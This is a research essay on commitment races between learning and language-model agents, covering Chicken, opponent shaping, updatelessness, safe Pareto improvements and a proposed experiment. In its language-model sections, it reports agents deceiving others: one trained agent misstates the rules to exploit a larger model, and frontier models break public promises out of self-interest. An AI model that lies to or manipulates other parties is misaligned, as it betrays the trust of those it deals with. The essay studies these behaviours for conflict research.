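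Continued exploration limits hardening. One common method rewards the learner for being unpredictable, with a weight called the temperature. By direct calculation, a driver with a temperature of 2 that keeps beating an opponent who always swerves never exceeds log-odds of 5 for going straight. It still swerves in 0.7% of rounds and could back down within ten steps. But designers often reduce exploration during training. In one experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the temperature falls in proportion to 1/log t. That schedule would let the ceiling on a Chicken driver's log-odds keep rising.

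### Frozen weights, flexible behaviour

Agents whose training has ended, such as M-FOS and SHAPER in the 2026 tournament, cannot unlearn a stance, no matter how often they crash. But the agent that Weis and colleagues tested still adapted to each opponent within a game, even though its weights were frozen.

Freezing an agent fixes how it responds to others, whether stubbornly or compliantly. M-FOS stayed stubborn, while the adaptive agent could still be extorted. Either stance is fixed only until the operators resume training or release a new version.

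### Binding in ignorance

Kokotajlo's agents gain by staying ignorant of their rivals, while a shaper normally gains from information about its rivals. But a shaper that learns its stance in advance can behave like Kokotajlo's agents.

A shaper trained only on naive learners, like M-FOS or SHAPER, has in effect committed to a stance without knowing its opponent's. But not knowing gave neither of these two an advantage over the other, since either would have earned more by recognising the other's stance and yielding.

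Knowing about an opponent becomes a disadvantage when the opponent can predict and exploit the response, as with the version of DUOS that learned to yield in Chicken. A designer who expects rivals to train against a known agent therefore has some reason to deploy one that ignores the rivals' stance. This is close to the motive of Kokotajlo's agents, except that the designer has it rather than the agent.

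### When both sides think they are being fair

Agents can clash even when they fully know each other's payoffs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues this using the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the same two ideas of fairness that divide the AIs in Kokotajlo's main example.

Stastny and colleagues produced a similar clash between trained agents. Alongside LOLA, they tested a version of tit-for-tat that learns to cooperate by a chosen standard of fairness and punishes departures from it. One standard was the highest total payoff, and the other also penalised inequality. The agents played a variant of the Coin Game where the players can collect some coins only together, and one player benefits more from these shared coins. Always collecting them gives the highest total payoff. Under the more equal arrangement, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a coin of its own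 without being punished.

Scores ran from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best outcome under either standard. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both aimed for the highest total and 0.95 when both took inequality into account. With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard.

The gap probably arises because players clash only when each player's standard favours that player. If the disadvantaged player cares about inequality, it takes coins that its partner regards as stolen, and the partner punishes it. If the standards are reversed, the disadvantaged player never takes the coins its partner would have allowed. The same is true of Kokotajlo's AIs in the earlier bargaining example. If they exchanged standards, they would ask for 5 and 6⅔ units instead of 6⅔ and 10, and both requests could be met.

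The punishment also resembles Kokotajlo's story, in which each AI has resolved to punish bullies. Stastny and colleagues' agents classified some moves as defection even though the other player was following its own impartial standard. Letting one agent switch standards raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent could switch.

Firmness has a limited payoff in the coordination game described earlier, where one option pays the players 4 and 1 and the other pays 2 each. If each player insists on the option it prefers, and neither policy can be exploited, the first gets at most 2 and the second at most 1, which is no more than each would have got by accepting the other's preferred option. Stastny and colleagues also proved that some such policies lead the players to punish each other permanently.

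These experiments reproduce the clash of norms but not the race to adopt them. The LOLA agents learned their norms during training and the experimenters gave the tit-for-tat agents theirs, so neither kind of agent adopted a norm early to pre-empt a rival.

### A delay before commitments bind

One proposed way out of commitment races, the Boomerang protocol, makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. A shared system, such as a public ledger, records when each agent announces its commitment. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that committed later can make this decision depend on the other's. In Chicken, the second driver to throw out the steering wheel can choose to take it back unless the first driver takes back theirs, which lets the first driver win without a crash.

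The protocol still rewards whoever announces first, but it gives both sides time to notice a clash and negotiate something better. It also depends on agents not making binding commitments elsewhere, and the second driver might refuse to withdraw because they want to build a reputation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, describes a further problem with conditional withdrawal in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs might each promise to drop a demand for 60% of a resource if the other has made an incompatible demand. But a rival that knows about this promise might demand more, so each AI may prefer an unconditional commitment. The Boomerang protocol reduces this problem by letting only one side make its decision conditional, but that side bears the whole loss from giving way.

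For learning agents, the nearest equivalent is a period of joint training before the designers freeze them. The extortioners that learned to cooperate did so in such a period. In Chicken, it would usually end the crashes by producing a winner and a loser. It would have to last more than 5,000 steps to outlast the hardening of both policies at log-odds of 12 and a learning rate of 1. Designers who knew its length in advance could train their agents to be firm enough to hold out until it ended. Learning agents also have no record of which committed first to settle which should yield.

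### Deciding in advance how to respond

An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a plan that covers everything it might later learn. It keeps to the plan even when new information makes a different action look better. Such an agent can plan to go straight against anyone who tries to make it swerve by committing first. If others can predict this, they gain nothing by committing first.

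Kokotajlo instead thinks updatelessness may cause races. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, before they have thought much about game theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Martín Soto debated the point in the comments on Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information, because an agent whose plan covers every discovery never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still decide how far its actions should depend on what it learns. Responding to others' commitments avoids conflict in some cases but invites exploitation in others. The right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose plans that clash.

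Even agents with identical beliefs can clash. Suppose an agent in Hutter's Chicken thinks that half of all opponents will go straight regardless, and that the other half will go straight only if they expect the agent to yield. Planning never to yield is worth 5 points on average, while planning to yield to any committed opponent is worth 0. Two agents with these beliefs will both plan never to yield, and they will crash even if each learns everything about the other.

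Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, and bargaining may be similar, because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share. One commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own reasoning but not on observations, so that thinking would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto answered that the boundary between reasoning and observation is unclear and that other agents might not adopt the same rule.

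A frozen shaper resembles an updateless agent whose initial beliefs come from its training opponents. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post, proposes that agents revise their initial beliefs, and then their plans, when they discover possibilities they had never considered. For a shaper, this would mean retraining after it meets a new kind of opponent. Retraining could end the crashes, but it might also make the agent easier to exploit.

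### Taking time and punishing in proportion

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that superintelligent agents would not have to hurry. On this view, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it examines the other agent's commitment. It should also punish excessive demands proportionately, so that a small disagreement does little damage.

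In the post's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. By direct calculation, if both claim d percent, between a half and two thirds of the pie, the same rule leaves each with 200 - 3d percent. Claims of 55% leave each with 35%, and claims of 60% leave each with 20%. Proportional punishment therefore works well only if the agents' ideas of a fair share are already close.

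Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy, yielding to any opponent that had made an irreversible demand without knowing about the exception. Yielding avoids a fight and does not encourage such demands, since the opponent did not know it would be rewarded. But if agents reason this way, an opponent benefits from making an irreversible demand in ignorance, and the race may return. A commenter had argued that refusing unfair demands punishes the earlier decision to make them, and that agents will learn to suspect anyone who arrives already committed. The author came to think this might be the better defence, but was less certain than before that such races end fairly.

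Both ideas have parallels among learners. Proportional punishment works much like the unbending policies that Chen and Fu studied, against which an extortioner learns to demand less. The exception for committed opponents resembles the way naive learners yield to SHAPER. Such an exception is safe only against opponents that did not anticipate it, which rules out SHAPER because it had trained against naive learners.

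### Making conflict less costly

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them do better, whatever strategies they began with and even if they disagree about what is fair. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a half share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Both keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, they will compete for control without the device. Another method is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something new for it to care about, so that others threaten this goal instead of what its owners value.

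The main objection to these agreements is that agents may demand more once conflict is less damaging. The Center answers that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the agreement. Existing proofs that agents would accept such agreements assume that each agent can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. They also make assumptions about how agents that refuse to take part will bargain. Agents might also favour different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

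Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, so hasty commitments could rule them out. Badly drafted safety rules could too. For example, a ban on changing an AI's values without human approval would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if no human could be reached.

Learning agents show why it matters that demands stay the same. Suppose the designers in Hutter's Chicken reduce the damage from a crash, so that each driver gets -10 instead of -30. A naive driver facing a stubborn opponent now loses a third as much in each crash, but its gradient is also a third as large, so it takes three times as long to back down. For small learning steps, its total loss compared with swerving from the start is unchanged.

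The designers would do better to reduce the real damage from a crash but keep training the driver as though the payoff were still -30. The driver then backs down as quickly as before, and the loss falls by two thirds. This is the learning version of bargaining as if conflict were still as damaging. But the designers know that crashes now do less damage, so deploying a driver that never yields is worthwhile if the chance of meeting another such driver is below 80%, up from 57%. An agreement to train drivers this way would therefore have to cover the designers' choice of algorithm as well as the payoffs used in training, and each side would need a way to check both.

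## Evidence from language-model agents, and the tests still missing

Most of the agents so far were small, with either a handful of adjustable probabilities or a neural network trained for a few simple games. Even the sequence models of Weis and colleagues learned to play only the prisoner's dilemma. Language models are trained on text about Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma before anyone trains them to play, and companies already deploy them to interact with other agents.

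### One language model shaping another

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model that Google released in 2024, to shape a second copy. Each move was a single letter, such as C or D.

A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner saw the moves from the previous round and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of each combination of moves since the trial began, which indirectly showed how its opponent was changing. It updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes.

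In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In their Chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and -5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Repeated game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
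|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma did much worse than the victim of an ordinary extortioner. A player can earn at least 1 by always defecting, so an extortioner has to leave its victim at least that much. By direct calculation, this limits the extortioner to about 3.67. Segura and colleagues' shaper began by cooperating often, then gradually cooperated less until it almost always defected while its opponent kept cooperating. The opponent may have kept cooperating because it had nearly stopped trying defection and so got little evidence that defecting would earn more.

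The Chicken result is harder to interpret because the shaper, which won consistently, also learned much more slowly than its opponent. Its learning rate was about a tenth of the opponent's, and the opponent updated five times in each trial before the shaper updated at all. Two naive learners also always ended with one winner and one loser, though the average of 2 doesn't show this. By the earlier calculation for such a pair, a much slower learner wins if it starts out going straight often enough, which with these payoffs means more than one time in seven. The models probably started above that, so a slow naive learner might have won too.

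Segura and colleagues ran a control in which one of two naive learners saw a count of earlier moves. The learner with the count won 80% of the runs. But it lost every run when they changed the letters that stood for its opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's starting policy. The shaper won against an opponent with the same changed letters, so the extra information alone did not produce its advantage. Because both learners in the control had the same learning rate, the control does not rule out that the shaper won by learning more slowly than its opponent.

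Every experiment in the study matched one shaper with one naive learner, so none tested two shapers against each other. Holding out in this version of Chicken is better than yielding only if the chance of a clash is below 25%, by the break-even formula from the section on theorems. A shaper trained on opponents that always give way would have no experience of that risk.

### Language-model shapers in self-play

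In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did train shapers against each other. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, with Advantage Alignment, one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues left out of their tournament. The method reinforces moves that help the other player when recent rounds have gone better for the agent than expected, and moves that hurt the other player when they have gone worse.

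In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector. In a game about dividing items, they earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, while two greedy agents earned 82.5. Every run without the shaping term ended in greedy play, as did two of the eight runs with it.

This is evidence that language-model shapers can learn to cooperate, but the conditions were favourable. Each agent trained against current and earlier versions of itself, and in the tests Piche and colleagues paired only agents from the same training run. The study did not include Chicken, and no published experiment appears to match separately trained language-model shapers in that game.

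Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against frozen ones. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from 2025, learned to exploit it, partly by misstating the rules to it. An agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A designer who chooses last can therefore exploit some language models, but has less to gain against one that reliably punishes greed.

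### Promises that bind and promises that don't

The clearest evidence on commitment comes from language models that were not learning. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyers and sellers. In the basic version, a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but does not raise its value to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing for the product, so a seller who foresees this does not adapt it.

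A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. If the buyer can let the option lapse and offer a new price, the contract no longer solves the problem. Yao and colleagues compared results under both versions with earlier results from human subjects.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
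|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option the buyer can renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option the buyer cannot renegotiate | 90.9% | 100% |

Each percentage for the AI pairs is based on 288 games. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the results for these three contracts. When Yao and colleagues lowered the option price so far that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product, no seller adapted it, so the models were not simply investing whenever they saw a binding option.

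These agents ignored promises that the other side would later have a reason to withdraw. In Chicken, agents that reason this way would probably swerve for a driver who could not turn the wheel, but not for one who only promised not to. An irreversible first move can also be a weakness. In the game these agents played, the seller who adapted first had nothing left to bargain with. But the order of moves was fixed, so neither side could rush to move first.

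Announcements without enforcement are even weaker. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents based on Llama models broke about 10% of their stated commitments in one repeated game and 99% in another. An experiment on commitment races therefore has to enforce commitments, because a rival has little reason to yield to an unenforced announcement.

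Contracts that need both sides' consent work much better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 from 2025, in four games where selfish play hurts everyone. Without contracts, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. When they could propose and accept contracts with payments that depended on each other's moves, they achieved 80%. These contracts are not unilateral commitments, so the result offers a possible remedy for commitment races but does not test whether they occur.

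*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports single rounds of Chicken between ten open models, from Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to newer ones such as Qwen 3.5. Granite 4.1 8B went straight 96% of the time and had the lowest score of the ten, 69.6 out of 100. The 3B and 30B versions of the same model never went straight and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. As in the 2026 tournament of learning agents, yielding did well when enough of the other agents did not yield.

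Mammadli and colleagues treat the choice of model as a game between deployers, who can switch models every round and cannot see which one their rival is using. Choosing a stubborn model in that setting is therefore not a commitment. Even a deployer who stays with one provider may not keep the same stance for long. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations.

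### A game in which a race would show

In a commitment race, an agent fixes its stance earlier when its rival can fix one earlier, and both would earn more if both waited. A high crash rate alone is not enough to identify this pattern. To test for it, an experiment has to control when each agent can bind itself and give both agents something useful to learn by waiting.

Suppose two agents have six days to choose one of two joint projects, one worth 12 and the other 6. Their chance of identifying the better project is 50% on day 1 and rises by 10 percentage points a day, reaching 100% on day 6. On any day, an agent may lock itself into a project and a demand for three quarters of that project's value. The other agent sees the lock and can accept the remaining quarter or get nothing. If both try to lock on the same day, a coin flip decides whose lock takes effect.

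If only agent A can lock, it should wait until day 6 and collect 9. If B can lock on day 4, A should lock on day 3, because waiting longer risks leaving it with a quarter. The table shows how the best day for A to lock depends on when B can first lock, assuming that B locks as soon as it can.

| First day B can lock | Day A should lock | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
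| Never | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.65 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When both agents can lock from the start, both lock on day 1 and each expects 4.5. If the rules made both wait until day 6, each would expect 6. This is a small commitment race, and an agent that is merely stubborn would not produce the same pattern of dates.

For learning agents, each day would be a block of rounds followed by an update, and locking would set an agent's learning rate to zero. To learn when to lock, the agents would need to train over many complete trials, as Segura and colleagues' shaper did. LOLA agents have no way to choose when to lock under their update rule, so they could take part only if their designers chose the day.

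A second version would remove the lock, so that agents settle on a move through learning alone. The experimenters could force B to keep exploring until a chosen day, since an agent that still tries both moves cannot settle very firmly on either. If A settled on its move earlier whenever B's exploration was due to end earlier, A would be racing without any explicit commitment device.

### What to vary

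| Factor | Settings | What a race predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a clash | Payoffs of 0, -5 and -20 | Fewer early locks as clashes get worse |
| Ratio of learning rates | Equal, 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 | A's dates follow B's opportunities even at equal rates |
| Look-ahead | Training that counts payoffs over 1, 5 or 20 of the rival's updates | Earlier locks when agents can learn from their later effects |
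| Training population | Naive learners, shapers or a mixture | Early locks persist among agents that have met other early lockers |
| What agents observe | The rival's lock at once, a day late or never | Little reason to hurry if the rival never sees the lock |
| Withdrawal | Impossible, costly or free | Little reason to hurry if withdrawal is free |

The clash payoff matters most when agents learn of each other's locks a day late, because both can then lock on the same day. With a clash payoff of 0, locking on day 1 is better than yielding if the chance of a clash is below 67%. With a clash payoff of -20, the chance must be below 17%.

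The cost of withdrawing should also have a threshold. An agent that locked on day 1 and met a rival who refused to yield would pay up to 2.25 to withdraw and accept the smaller share. If withdrawing costs less than that, the lock should have little influence on a rival who understands the payoffs. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that current frontier models would understand them.

The experimenters could also vary what the agents observe by letting each one read the program that controls the other's moves, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). This would help distinguish the effect of seeing that a rival has locked in a commitment from the effect of seeing how the rival would respond if the agent locked in its own.

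Two controls are important for language models. One gives B a button that does nothing. If A locks earlier because B has the button, A is reacting to the wording of the game instead of a real threat. The other lowers the demand from three quarters to one half. Locking on day 5 is then worth 5.7, less than the 6 an agent expects from waiting, so agents that follow the payoffs should wait even if both can lock early.

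### What to measure

Experimenters can easily record when an agent commits if it uses an explicit lock, but otherwise they need a test for when its learned stance has become fixed. *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (2026) usefully defines an agent as committed once some outcomes are persistently out of its reach.

Experimenters could save a copy of a learning agent after each update and train each copy for a fixed period against an opponent that never yields. The agent's stance is fixed after the last copy that learns to yield. The training period should match how long the agents will actually interact.

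*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) proposes running a language model on the same task several times and comparing its internal activity at the same step in each run. Very similar activity across runs suggests that the model has already settled on an interpretation. This could reveal an early decision before it affects any moves, but a model can still abandon a plan it has settled on when a rival locks in its choice first.

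When an agent's stance becomes fixed, the experimenters should record its chance of identifying the better project and what it had observed of its rival. They should then record how often the agents clash, how many updates each clash lasts and how it ends. A clash that ends with one agent yielding differs from one that ends with both moderating their demands, even if the total payoff is the same.

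The agents must also play against partners from separate training runs. Eight runs per condition would give 28 pairings between different runs, plus eight in which an agent plays a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for DUOS, within and across five training runs. Each pairing needs many games, because Mammadli and colleagues found that single-round comparisons between models became stable only at about 150 repetitions.

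### Results for and against a race

The best evidence for a race would be that agents lock earlier when their rival's first opportunity comes earlier, and that both get higher payoffs when the rules make them wait. The effect should appear in cross-play and largely disappear when agents can't see each other's locks or can withdraw them without penalty. It should also persist when the agents have equal learning rates, since unequal rates may explain Segura and colleagues' result in Chicken.

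If agents clash often but commit on the same day regardless of what their rivals can do, they are being stubborn rather than racing. If they commit earlier in response to their rivals, but making them all wait helps only one of them, they are competing for an advantage without the shared loss that defines a race. Clashes that end after a few updates would be evidence against the lasting harm Kokotajlo describes, even if the agents hurried to commit.

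Finding no early locks would be informative only if the agents could learn good timing. The condition in which B can never lock checks this, because A should then learn to wait until day 6. If A locks at random even in that condition, the experiment has not tested the idea.

### The missing theorem

A theorem could show whether such results should extend beyond one small game. Suppose two designers each have a learning agent whose policy they can freeze on any date and unfreeze for a known penalty, and both designers learn more about the game over time. The most useful theorem would give the conditions on payoffs, timing and reversibility under which this game has an equilibrium where neither designer freezes early. Ideally, it would also give the conditions under which every equilibrium involves early freezing.

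In the project game, let F(t) be the payoff from locking first on day t if the other agent yields, and let W be the payoff each agent expects if both wait. Waiting is stable only if F(t) is no greater than W on every earlier day. With a demand for 75%, F(5) is 8.55 and W is 6, so waiting is not stable. The demand would have to fall to about 53% before neither agent gained by locking on day 5.

The difficulty is that F(t) depends on how the other agent responds, which its designer also chooses. An agent that refuses to yield to early locks makes locking early less attractive and could make waiting stable. But if a rival locks on day 1 anyway, refusing to yield lowers the agent's expected payoff by 2.25. The theorem would have to show when designers would choose such an agent despite this potential loss.

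Economists have studied parts of this problem. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) reviews work on games in which players choose when to act, including a 1990 paper by Hamilton and Slutsky that distinguishes two kinds of early move. In the first, players choose when to move and see each other's timing before acting. In the second, a player who moves early must commit to a particular action without knowing whether the rival is also moving early. Kokotajlo's agents are closer to the second case, but a theorem about learning agents would also need to allow for stances that harden gradually.

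The theorem should also let designers choose not to commit. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) shows that a leader restricted to certain kinds of commitment can earn less than its lowest payoff in the ordinary simultaneous game, whereas a leader free not to commit can always get at least that much. Learning algorithms may offer only crude ways to bind an agent, such as freezing all its parameters. Leaving the agent free to learn could therefore sometimes be better, even when no rival is waiting to commit.
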